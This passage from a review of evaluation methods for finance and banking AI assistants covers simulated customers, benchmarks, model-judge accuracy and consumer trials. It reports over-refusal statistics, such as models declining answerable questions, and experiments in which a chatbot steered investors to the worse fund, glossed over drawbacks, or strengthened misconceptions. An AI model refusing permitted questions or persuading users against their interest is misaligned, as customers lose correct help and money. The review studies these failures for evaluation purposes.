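Simulated customers tended to give more of the relevant details at once than people did, and to complain less when the agent made a mistake. Both habits make the agent's job easier. In τ-Banking, scripts have the customer withhold some facts until the right moment, which should reduce the first problem, but they do not make the customer terse, confused or angry.

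More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. On an index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to act more like the human participants, some of its behavior moved closer to theirs, but its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Giving simulators profiles of individual users may work better. Zhou and colleagues cite *SimulatorArena* (2025), by Dou and colleagues, in which simulators with such profiles agreed more closely with human ratings, although mainly in ordinary chat and not in tasks with tools.

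The study also compared τ-bench's automatic check with participants' judgments of whether the agent had succeeded. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement must arise because customers who receive a friendly confirmation cannot tell when the agent has changed the wrong record. But the check can also reject an acceptable solution, and Zhou and colleagues note that later audits found faults in the tasks and scoring of this version of τ-bench. Because people and simulators were given the same tasks, those faults are a bigger problem for the absolute scores than for the comparison between the two groups.

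In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found errors in both directions. They first changed only the model that played the customer in τ-bench's 115 shopping tasks and kept GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A gap that large between two agents would look like a clear win for the higher scorer, so scores with different simulated customers are not comparable.

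They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. On the tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. Part of the gap between 0% and 30.8% would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the researchers had set the difficulty levels from only five attempts per task. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

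The differences between groups of people are harder to dismiss. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The dialect gap remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A bank that tested an agent with only one kind of simulated customer could miss a gap like this.

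The causes of failure also differed. In a sample of 45 failed conversations of each kind, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of failures with people and 40.0% of failures with simulated customers. People misunderstood their instructions or carried out only part of them. The experiment may explain some of this, because paid participants playing a role have less reason to get the details right than customers dealing with their own money. But real customers have no written instructions to consult, and an agent in a bank has to cope with their mistakes too.

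Neither study covers banking, so a bank cannot predict how an agent would do with its customers by subtracting 14 points from the agent's τ-Banking score. The gap depends on the agent, the tasks, the simulator and the people. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. With one attempt at each of 30 tasks, a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. That is precise enough to identify an agent that works only with cooperative customers, but not to choose between two good agents.

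## Real customer questions marked by people and by models

Researchers can avoid the flaws of simulated customers by testing models on questions that real customers have asked. Both the wording and the missing details are then authentic. But a real question comes with no answer to check against, and sometimes nobody could answer it without more information. Someone has to decide what a good reply would contain, and a person or a model has to mark each reply.

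### How customers word their questions

Customers ask short questions. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) compared real users' questions with ones that language models had written from company filings. The real questions averaged 9.91 words, compared with 19.55 when a model wrote the question and its answer in a single step. A ten-word question has little room for an amount, a rate, a term and a payment frequency, all of which BankMathBench's basic questions had to include.

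The researchers then split the work into stages. A model wrote a question about a passage, and a later step rewrote it to match the length, formality and style of real questions. For example, "What is the minimum credit score required for mortgage approval?" became "min credit score for mortgage". The rewritten questions averaged 8.85 words.

To compare the mix of question types, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For each type, let p be its share of the real questions, q its share of the generated ones, and m the average of p and q. The divergence adds up over all the types:

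`½ Σ p × log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q × log₂(q ÷ m)`

It is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no type in common. These invented figures give a sense of the scale:

| | Short fragments | "How do I ..." | "What is ..." | Divergence from real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Generated in one step | 0% | 5% | 95% | 0.40 |
| Rewritten | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.04 |

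In the study, rewriting cut the divergence from 0.434 to 0.041, so the mix of types nearly matched that of real questions. The rewritten questions were still more repetitive, with distinct word pairs making up 45.1% of all word pairs, compared with 72.1% in the real ones. They were also still about company filings, so even a question with the length and style of a customer's message could be one that no savings customer would ask.

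For part of their training data, Katerenchuk and colleagues filtered real questions, keeping only those that contained no personal details and had appeared more than a set number of times. This protects privacy but removes unusual questions, which are probably the hardest for an assistant.

### FinRAG-12B's test on questions from three institutions

More than 40 financial institutions use FinRAG-12B, a model that the banking software company Backbase developed from Google's Gemma 3. The model answers from passages retrieved by a search system, cites them, and replies "I don't know" if they do not contain the answer.

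Before reporting results with live users, the developers tested the model on 258 stored questions from three institutions, about topics such as accounts, loans, branch hours and business services. Each question came with five passages, most of which were distractors. It also had a reference answer written by human annotators and a label for whether the passages were enough to answer the question. A small model called JudgeLM compared each reply with the reference answer, and GPT-4.1 graded the citations.

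| Model | Answer quality (1–10) | Citation quality (0–100) | F1 on answerable questions | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.70 | 80.2 | 0.964 | 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.72 | 70.8 | 0.900 | 20.2% |
| FinRAG-12B | 6.21 | 73.1 | 0.936 | 12.0% |

F1 here combines the share of the model's answers that were correct with the share of answerable questions that it answered.

The developer ran this test itself and chose the questions, the competing models and the judges. The questions are private, so nobody else can repeat the test. Unlike the other two models, FinRAG-12B had also been trained on the test's instructions. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so beating it is weak evidence of how FinRAG-12B compares with the models a bank could buy at the end of 2026.

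The citation scores are hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 judged its own citations along with its rivals', but it came last, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. Katerenchuk and colleagues attribute Gemma's high score to citing many passages regardless of relevance. If they are right, the measure rewards excessive citation, which makes answers harder to check, and FinRAG-12B's lead of 2.3 points over GPT-4.1 means little.

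### Too few refusals and too many

Suppose the customer who wants to close a savings account early asks what rate they will get. The passages the assistant has determine whether it should answer.

| | The assistant answers | The assistant says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable:** the passages give the 1% early-closure rate | The customer gets the right rate | The customer waits for staff to look up something the assistant already had |
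| **Unanswerable:** the passages give only the 4% rate for the full year | The customer may close the account expecting too much | The customer goes to staff, who can check the terms |

An assistant needs to decline some questions to avoid inventing answers, but it is useless if it declines them all. The Backbase team calls Gemma's decline rate of 4.3% too low and GPT-4.1's 20.2% too high, and presents its own model's 12.0% as a balance between them. But the right rate depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable, which the paper does not report.

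Another result in the paper shows that at least 47 of the test questions, or 18%, are unanswerable. An experimental version of the model, which learned from all the training data at once, declined 120 questions (46.5%), and 47 of those refusals (39%) were correct. FinRAG-12B declined only 31 questions, so it answered at least 16 that it should have declined. Gemma answered at least 36 such questions. GPT-4.1 declined 52, which is not obviously too many, though its low F1 suggests that some of those questions were answerable.

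The paper does report how many refusals were correct for a version trained in two stages, like the final model. That version declined 34 questions, 19 of them rightly and 15 wrongly. It therefore answered at least 28 of the unanswerable questions, more than the 19 it declined. A bank should ask a supplier what share of unanswerable questions the model declines and what share of answerable ones, because a single refusal rate can look balanced while many of the individual decisions are wrong.

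*RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 1,178 exam-style questions in English and Chinese and for 842 versions with a necessary condition missing. A model should answer the complete questions and recognise that the incomplete ones have no justified answer. In one published example, GPT-5.1-mini chose an answer to an incomplete question about bond yields and gave its confidence as 85.

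| Model | English, complete | English, incomplete | Chinese, complete | Chinese, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.80% | 79.23% | 80.24% | 75.39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.42% | 89.10% | 10.53% | 84.57% |

In Chinese, GPT-OSS-120B got nine out of ten complete questions wrong, which is what would happen if it declined almost everything. Replies cut off by a length limit may also have contributed. On the incomplete questions alone, it would look like the more careful model. Dai and colleagues describe consistent drops in scores when conditions are missing, but GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose in both languages.

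### Asking for evidence in a risk review

When information is missing, the best response is often to ask for it. *FinRiskAtlas* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do this in risk review, the work of checking customers and transactions for fraud, money laundering and breaches of the rules. The benchmark is in Chinese, and most of the team work at the payments company Ant International.

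One part of it, FinRisk-Ask, replays 104 reviews that professionals had completed. At each of 680 points, the model sees only what the reviewer knew at the time and must either proceed or ask for one piece of evidence. A request earns credit only if it matches a need that later evidence in the case revealed and experts verified. The reviewers asked at 583 points and proceeded at 97, so a model that always asked would agree with them 86% of the time. Zhong and colleagues therefore also report agreement for each action separately.

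| Model | Asked when the reviewer asked | Requests that matched a real need | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-2.6-1T | 96.57% | 82.58% | about 80% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 57.80% | 87.67% | 50.68% |

Qwen's requests were better targeted, but it asked too rarely, which was unusual. All 32 models in the comparison agreed with the reviewers more often on asking than on proceeding, with a median gap of 46 points. The agents in FinCosmos, however, asked too little and left more than a third of the unstated details unexplored. The difference may come from the set-up, since FinRisk-Ask offers asking as one of two explicit choices, while an agent in FinCosmos has to notice that something is missing. A bank could test whether listing asking as an option in its assistant's instructions produces more questions, but it would also need to count the unnecessary ones. The reviewers' choices are an imperfect standard,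 because another competent reviewer might have proceeded where the first one asked.

The rest of the benchmark has 9,742 questions and links each score to a specific task. Of its 53 sets of questions, 42 test knowledge of finance, law and risk, and 11 test operations such as extracting facts from a record, matching the names of institutions, grading a risk or choosing the legal provision that applies. For each operation, the researchers fixed in advance what the model would see, what it had to decide and produce, and how they would score it. They do not average the 11 scores, because a model's skill at legal opinions does not help a bank that needs to match names.

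Model rankings differed widely between operations. The average rank correlation between two operations was 0.42, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between matching institutions and grading risks was −0.03. Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K3 were 0.01 points apart on the knowledge questions, but Gemini led by 14.10 points on choosing legal provisions and Kimi led by 8.47 on predicting legal outcomes.

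The researchers also calculated how many points a firm would lose by choosing the model with the best knowledge score instead of the best model for each task. It would lose nothing on grading risks, because the same model was best at both, but 18.01 points on extracting information and 11.21 on calculation. Some of this loss is chance, since each model answered each question once and the top scorer of 33 was probably lucky, but luck is unlikely to account for 18 points. These results give a bank good reason to test a model on the task it will perform, even if the model already leads a general financial benchmark.

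### Investors' questions and live markets

BizFinBench.v2 has the largest collection of real users' questions described here, but the users are investors. Guo and colleagues took 28,860 questions from a share-trading information platform covering the Chinese and US markets. Software grouped the queries and removed personal data. Ten front-line staff then screened them, and six senior experts checked the result. They threw out invalid and duplicate items but kept some of the users' typing errors and irrelevant remarks.

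The benchmark tested 21 models, and two financial experts who had not helped to build it answered questions for comparison.

| Task | Questions | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause of an unusual market move | 3,963 | Gemini 3, 64.8% | 92.6% |
| Answer follow-up questions in a long conversation | 4,497 | GPT-5, 90.8% | 98.0% |
| Check whether financial data are accurate | 3,803 | Gemini 3, 69.7% | 94.5% |
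| Calculate financial indicators | 2,000 | GPT-5, 89.2% | 100% |
| Put events in order | 3,944 | Gemini 3, 69.5% | 91.7% |
| Reason about a "what if" question | 604 | GPT-5, 83.9% | 100% |
| Rate users' sentiment | 4,000 | DeepSeek-R1, 23.9% | 57.9% |
| Rank companies from their reports | 2,000 | GPT-5, 54.1% | 96.0% |
| Predict a share's closing price | 4,049 | Qwen3-235B, 36.9% | 32.3% |

GPT-5 had the highest average, 61.5%, just ahead of Gemini 3 with 61.3%. The experts averaged 84.8%, which Guo and colleagues treat as the standard for practical use, though that average comes from two people and includes tasks they found hard. The best model beat the experts only on price prediction. On the other tasks, the models came closest to the experts on follow-up questions, where the earlier conversation supplies the context. They were much further behind when they had to pick the relevant facts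 out of a lot of material, as an assistant must to find one clause in a bank's terms.

Price prediction is one of two online tasks, which use current market data so that the answers cannot be in the models' training data. A forecast counts as right if it is within 1% of the closing price. If a share's daily moves have a standard deviation of 2%, a forecast that repeats yesterday's price would be right about 38% of the time, so the results may not show skill in either the models or the experts.

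In the other online task, six models each managed a simulated portfolio of 10,000 at real prices, making a decision every hour. DeepSeek-R1 gained 47.34%, but at one point its portfolio had fallen 53% from its peak. The other five lost between 2.11% and 13.80%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained about 6%. GPT-5, which led on the question set, came last. Each model had only one portfolio over one period, so a few lucky trades could have decided the order, and the result is weak evidence that scores on the question set fail to predict trading performance.

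Asking the models to reason step by step lowered most of their scores. Gemini 3's score on price prediction fell from 34.9% to 0.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 39.5% to 13.7%. Guo and colleagues attribute the drops to errors that accumulate over long chains of reasoning. Such steep drops could also occur if the scoring program rejected the format of the replies, as may have happened with Qwen3 8B on BankMathBench.

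### Public assistants on consumers' questions

Many people take money questions to a general chatbot instead of their bank. In September 2025, Which?, a British consumer organisation, put 40 common questions to six AI tools, using a clean browser each time. The questions covered money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. The organisation's experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked 228 replies for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included giving suitable warnings.

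In 2026, Which? tested the free versions of five tools on 15 questions, all about personal finance. Its researchers gave up to 20 points for each of five slightly different criteria.

| Tool | 2025, four subjects | 2026, personal finance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% |
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 55% | – |

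The questions and criteria changed, so the lower figures for 2026 do not show that the tools got worse. The totals also cover more than accuracy, so a score of 60% does not mean that six answers in ten were right. Perplexity tied with ChatGPT on accuracy, at 58%, but its total also reflects a mark of 47% for ethical responsibility. Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI reported different results from its own test with ChatGPT's search function on. Both objections have some merit, and the gaps between tools with neighbouring scores are too small to guide a choice between them.

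The individual replies are more useful than the overall scores. The 2025 test included a question about how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs (tax-free savings accounts), although the allowance was £20,000. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules, while Gemini, Perplexity and Meta AI corrected it. Meta AI had the lowest overall score, but it would have served a customer with this question better than ChatGPT.

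The tools were inconsistent in how they handled unstated details. When the researchers asked in 2026 how much they could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for details including salary and deposit, while the two Google tools at first asked only about salary. But when a question about travel insurance did not name a country, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity gave information that did not apply in the UK. A missing salary may be easier to notice than a missing country, because a model cannot calculate a loan without a salary but can assume the United States without saying so. A model can make a similar assumption about the early-closure customer's unnamed account whenever a standard rate is available.

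### Staff ratings and automatic measures

The FCA tested whether automatic measures could replace expert marking. In *Money Talks*, Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write simple definitions of 241 financial and economic terms, each with an example. They used three kinds of prompt with each model, producing six sets of definitions. Two FCA staff members marked each set from 1 to 5 on accuracy, absence of misinformation, absence of jargon and the quality of the example.

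The headline result, that over 90% of responses scored 4 or 5, is true of the average over the four criteria (about 92% for each model) but not of every criterion. For absence of jargon, the share was about 83% for GPT-3.5 and 90% for GPT-4, and in one of the six sets it was 72.9%. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 82.2% to 94.4% depending on the prompt.

The automatic measures were a readability formula, which counts long sentences and difficult words, and a score for how close a definition was in meaning to one written by people. Neither was clearly related to the total staff rating. The only significant link with any of the four ratings was that definitions closer to the human version were more likely to score well on accuracy, possibly because the markers had that version to compare with.

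Ahmed and colleagues examined 49 cases in which the two methods disagreed sharply. In 21, staff gave high marks to a definition that was harder to read than the human one. In 15, they liked a definition that explained the term differently. In the other 13, staff gave low marks to text that was close to the original or easy to read, often because the examples were childish. The prompts had asked for language suited to an eight-year-old, and one definition explained compound interest using the example of money fruit.

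The automatic measures may still have some value despite the weak correlation. Nearly all the ratings were 4 or 5, which left little variation for any measure to match, and a test with more bad definitions might have shown a stronger correlation. The measures also assess different things, since financial regulators are poor judges of what a typical customer finds hard to read. But a bank could not have used either score to find the inaccurate definitions in this set.

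### How often model judges are wrong

Unlike a readability formula, a model judge can assess meaning, but its accuracy depends heavily on whether it is given the correct answer. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with full answers. Experts then marked 1,200 model responses to these questions and 40 general ones. The researchers measured how well five model judges agreed with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

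GPT-4o had to pick the correct response from each pair, using its own answer as the reference. Its kappa was 0.86 on questions it could answer correctly and 0.16 on those it could not. It had answered only 68.1% of the finance questions correctly, so its judgment was close to chance on a large part of the test. Giving the judge a reference answer from an expert largely solved the problem. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B judged better with an expert's answer than GPT-4o did without one.

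However, the reference has to be right. When the researchers substituted deliberately wrong references on a subset of questions, kappa fell from 0.69 to 0.21. References written by models are risky for the same reason. Of the 40 existing answers to the general questions, all written by GPT-4, 15 were wrong or contained invalid reasoning. The experts' questions and answers took about an hour each to write, clean and check, so a reliable key of 258 items would take a bank roughly 258 hours of professional time.

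Clear marking instructions also help. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a model judge's scores correlated with expert grades at 0.204 without a detailed marking scheme and 0.627 with one. Human graders using the scheme reached 0.965. In *FinLFQA* (2025), GPT-4o's marks for 50 answers correlated with those of finance-trained raters at 0.853 overall, but at only 0.630 on whether the evidence supported the claims. GPT-4.1 had to assess much the same quality in FinRAG-12B's citations, without a reference answer.

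Some published evidence that model judges are reliable is weaker than it looks. *Fin-RATE* (2026) reports agreement of 89% to 90% between people and a panel of model judges, but the researchers chose the judges' weights to maximise agreement with human ratings, so the figure would probably be lower on new answers. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) validates its judges with a kappa of 0.64 to 0.84, but that kappa measures agreement between pairs of human annotators, not between annotators and judges. In *Fund2Persona* (2026), people and model judges preferred the same piece of financial advice in 78.7% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

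Human markers are an imperfect standard too, because they often disagree. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, three experts marked each response and were unanimous on only 54% of them. The researchers left out the 14% with no usable consensus, so the published kappas apply to the clearer cases. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), agreement among five experts fell below the usual thresholds on every criterion, although it was higher for relevance and factual accuracy than for clarity and completeness. A bank can expect its markers to agree more often on whether £10,050 is the right amount than on whether the reply explained it well enough. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends sending strong disagreements to an expert instead of averaging the marks.

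A judge also needs facts about the particular business. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, point out that the same statement can be true for one firm and false for another. Their system, built at Meta, separates the agent's failures from those caused by missing business information. If an assistant quotes the wrong early-closure rate, the bank needs to know whether the terms were missing from its document store, because a better model would not fix that.

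They also show how a judge's mistakes distort a reported error rate. Suppose a judge flags 80% of wrong answers but also 10% of right ones. If 20% of an assistant's answers are wrong, the judge will flag 24% of them all (0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%). If the true rate falls to 10%, it will flag 17%. The assistant has improved by ten points, but the judge's figures show only seven. The bank can recover the true rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the reported one and dividing by the difference between the judge's two rates:

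`(24% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%) = 20%`

Measuring how often the judge misses errors and how often it raises false alarms requires a sample of answers that people have marked carefully. Both rates can change, so Luo and Gao advise measuring them again after any change to the product, the mix of questions, the marking guidelines or the judge.

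## Trials with consumers

In a trial, researchers give people an assistant and record what they understand and choose. A bank can't learn this by marking the assistant's replies, however well it marks them. A marker could give full points to an early-closure answer that states both the £10,050 and the £150 of lost interest, but the bank would need a trial to find out how many people read that answer and still close an account they would have been better off keeping.

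The strongest trials assign people to groups at random. The groups then differ only by chance and in the help they get, so a clear difference in their choices must come from that help.

### The FCA's savings-account experiment

Alongside their test of simple definitions, Ahmed and colleagues asked 9,305 UK adults to play the part of a saver who has emergency savings, can put away £200 a month, won't need the money for a year and wants the best interest rate on cash. Participants chose between an easy access account, a fixed-term account, a cash ISA and a regular saver, which was the right choice.

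One group had a page of questions and answers written by people, a second had the same page plus an optional chatbot, and a third had only the chatbot. Participants could not type questions into the chatbot. If they opened it, they saw a message about savings options and could click on up to three follow-up questions. A language model had written all the replies in advance, and the researchers had checked them for accuracy.

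| | Page only | Page plus chatbot | Chatbot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right account | 49% | 48% | 37% |
| Correct answers about savings accounts | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| Opened the chatbot | – | 58% | 74% |
| Median time on the task, if they opened it | – | 181 seconds | 127 seconds |
| Median time on the task, if they did not | 131 seconds | 82 seconds | 9 seconds |

With about 3,100 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between groups is about 2.5 percentage points either way. Adding a chatbot to the page may therefore have made people's choices slightly better or slightly worse, but replacing the page with the chatbot clearly made them worse.

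Part of the 12-point drop comes from the 26% of the chatbot-only group who never opened the chatbot and so saw no guidance. If 25% of them chose correctly by guessing among the four accounts, and 49% would have done so with the page, the missing guidance explains about six of the 12 points. The rest must come from people who opened the chatbot. Even those who clicked on a follow-up question chose the right account only 40% of the time, although they were probably more interested than average. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's larger blocks of text were partly to blame, but they can't confirm this because the chatbot differed from the page in both wording and layout.

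The harm barely showed in the comprehension scores, so a bank that tested an assistant by asking customers what they had learned would have missed most of it. In the page-only group, 92% of people knew how a regular saver differs from an easy access account, but only 49% picked the right account for the saver described. A satisfaction survey could have misled the bank, since people offered the chatbot were more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future.

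The experiment is weak evidence about the assistants that banks use now. A live assistant could have asked the saver about their plans and explained why one account suited them, or made mistakes of the kind that the researchers' checks removed. The preset questions may also have put people off, as participants clicked on fewer than one of the three on average. Nobody opened a real account or lost any interest by choosing badly, and everyone used a desktop or laptop. The experiment does establish that one accurate text can lead to worse choices than another, a difference that marking for accuracy would not detect.

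Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier FCA trial (Chak and others, 2022) in which a simple tool without a language model significantly improved borrowers' decisions about repaying debts. That tool recommended how to divide repayments between debts, whereas the researchers had told the savings chatbot's model not to give financial advice. A specific recommendation may be easier to act on than a list of things to consider, but the two trials differ in too many other ways to prove this.

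### Finding out what an investor wants

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested an AI adviser in live conversations. They recruited 64 people at a university and analysed the results of 60. Each participant read a story of 150 to 200 words about an investor and then played that investor. The story implied three preferences, such as regular dividends or a particular industry, without listing them. The adviser, a small model (Llama 3.1 8B), asked questions to find out these preferences. It then discussed four shares with the participant, who ranked the shares by how much they wanted to invest in each.

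The model identified 70% of the investors' preferences on average, while a human expert doing the same job identified 85%. The model came close to the expert for two of the three investors. For the third, who liked undervalued companies and taking risks, the model identified 53% and the expert 89%, where random guessing would have scored 50%. The expert held only nine conversations, so the 85% represents 23 of 27 preferences.

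Some of the errors started with the participants, who confused growth shares with value shares or contradicted themselves. The model then added errors by recording preferences they had not expressed. A savings customer could similarly mislead a model by calling an account "fixed" when only its rate is fixed, and the model would get the wrong answer even if it asked every necessary question.

The researchers measured the quality of the decisions by the rank correlation between each participant's ranking and an expert's. A negative correlation means that participants tended towards the reverse of the expert's order.

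| Adviser | All participants | Most preferences identified | Half or fewer identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the investor | 0.11 | – | – |
| Used the preferences it had recorded | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| The same, with an extroverted manner | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| The same, with a conscientious manner | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

Participants chose much better when the adviser had understood them. This doesn't prove that misunderstanding caused the bad rankings, because someone confused by investment terms is likely to do badly at both stages. Still, an adviser that acts confidently on the wrong preferences could easily do more harm than one that knows nothing about the customer.

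Satisfaction was a poor guide to quality. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their overall satisfaction at 5.69 for the adviser that used their preferences and 5.35 for the one that did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people could not tell the better adviser from the worse one. That conclusion is too strong for a comparison of 29 people, especially as most ratings slightly favoured the better adviser. More worryingly, when the advisers differed in manner, participants were significantly more willing to use the extroverted one again (5.46 against 4.89), although their rankings were further from the expert's after talking to it. It spoke more positively and tended to pass over serious drawbacks. The paper reports no significant difference in ranking quality between the two manners, so it is safe to conclude only that the more popular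 adviser did not lead to better decisions.

### A chatbot with a fund to promote

A larger experiment shows how much depends on the instructions a model gets. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people decide how much to invest in each of six periods and then choose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One fund took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. The other took 6 units and 3%. If *x* is the payment, the investor's return is proportional to:

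`First fund: (x − 2) × 0.91`

`Second fund: (x − 6) × 0.97`

For a payment of 45, these come to 39.13 and 37.83, so the first fund is better. For a payment of 100, they come to 89.18 and 91.18, so the second is better. The funds break even at about 66.7. For any other given payment, the same fund pays more whatever the index does, so the right answer doesn't depend on attitude to risk.

When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini which of two funds was better, it picked the right one in 99% of 1,000 tests. In the experiment, they instead told it to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random. Human advisers had the same task and earned a commission if they succeeded.

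| Source of advice | Right choices when it promoted the better fund | Right choices when it promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 88.6% | 34.8% |
| People who work as financial advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% |
| People without that background | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose correctly. The chatbot prevented or caused many mistakes, depending on an instruction that the investor could not see. Telling people that the chatbot came from their bank, and that the bank might benefit from their choice, made no detectable difference. But they did not learn which fund the bank preferred, and a more specific warning might have worked better.

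Knowledge only partly protected people from bad advice. Those who invested enough for the second fund to be better chose it 88% of the time without advice, perhaps because it had the lower percentage fee. When the chatbot argued for the other fund, fewer than half of them chose correctly. There were only 200 human professionals, and their results were too close to the chatbot's to rank the two with confidence.

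People had little reason to check what the chatbot told them because the stakes were tiny. In the two examples above, the wrong fund would cost an investor about 4p to 6p on average. People might take more care with their own savings. Even so, GPT-5 mini would have scored 99% on this problem, and that score would not have measured what customers would do once a bank had added its own instructions. Banks need to test the chatbot with those instructions in place.

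None of the chatbots in the experiment was designed only to help users. The closest was the one that promoted the better fund, and about 11% of the people who talked to it still chose the worse one. Some users therefore seem likely to make the wrong decision even when an assistant argues for the right one.

### How much of the advice people use

That loss can be much larger when people already have a plan. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imagined pension balance among 11 products. They then showed each participant either a risky recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one from GPT-4o, and let them revise their choice. Both models had received the same information about the products.

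About 37% of the difference between the models' recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. If one model had recommended putting 60% of the money in shares and the other 20%, the two groups would have ended up about 15 points apart instead of 40. In all, 81% of people changed their portfolios, and those who did typically moved about halfway towards the advice. A short explanation of the reasoning had no detectable effect.

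The advice changed how much risk people took, but the two groups did not differ detectably in return relative to risk. Choi and colleagues had no group without advice, so they can't say whether either recommendation left people better off. Still, the result means that a bank should not expect the full difference in quality between two models to reach its customers. Much more of the difference might reach customers who have no plan to fall back on, or whose assistant carries out the transaction itself.

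*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people, about a quarter of whom served as advisers. The rest decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to charity if they won, after talking to ChatGPT, a human adviser or nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed how they divided the money. Unlike the choice of fund, that decision has no correct answer, so people may have seen less reason to follow advice.

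A chatbot's instructions also affect what people believe about money. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) reports three studies on financial misconceptions, with belief measured from −100 to 100. A chatbot instructed to correct a misconception reduced belief in it by about 49 points more than an unrelated task did. A chatbot told only to discuss the misconception had no effect on average, but it increased the share of people who became more convinced of the misconception from 10.8% to 27.6%.

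In another of the studies, the correction was still detectable ten days later. Ross and colleagues measured beliefs, not financial decisions, so nobody knows whether participants went on to manage their money better. A bank customer may ask about early closure firmly believing that the full rate applies, and an assistant that discusses the plan agreeably could strengthen that belief.

Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Yang and others in which customers of a savings bank were more willing to follow AI investment advice when a human adviser was also involved. Following advice is useful only if the advice is good, so a bank that adds an adviser to reassure customers should also have the adviser check the AI's answer.

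### What a medical trial can tell a bank

The best-known evidence of a gap between how models perform alone and how people perform with them comes from medicine. In a study separate from the review of benchmarks, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. A later revision of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises the results. The three models did well on the scenarios when working alone. People who used them were no better than a control group at choosing the right care and worse at identifying the relevant conditions, partly because people and models exchanged incomplete information and people had trouble using the models' suggestions.

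The first of these problems is very likely to affect banks. A customer who doesn't know that the opening date matters won't mention it, just as a patient may leave out a symptom that seems irrelevant. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that what people write affects the financial advice they get. The researchers asked 1,000 US adults to write their own requests and put these to GPT-5.2. Men's requests led to higher recommended shareholdings than women's, and about two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what they wrote. The rest came from the model, which gave different advice when the researchers changed only the stated gender. A more structured request, with full details of the person's finances, improved some of the advice. The study simulated what would happen if people followed the advice, so it does not show what anyone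 would do.

A bank can solve part of this problem in a way that a general medical chatbot can't, because it already has the opening date, balance and terms of the savings account, while only the patient can report a pain. An assistant with access to those records needs the customer to supply only the intended closing date and perhaps which account they mean. But the records won't show why the customer wants the money or whether they have a cheaper way to get it.

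The fund experiment suggests that people also have difficulty using suggestions when they choose between products. This difficulty matters less when a request has a single correct result. If the assistant can show the exact payout and carry out the closure after the customer confirms it, the customer doesn't have to turn a general suggestion into a decision. The size of the medical gap does not carry over, because it depends on the scenarios, the models and how people interacted with them. The medical participants were also making simulated decisions, as in most of the financial trials.

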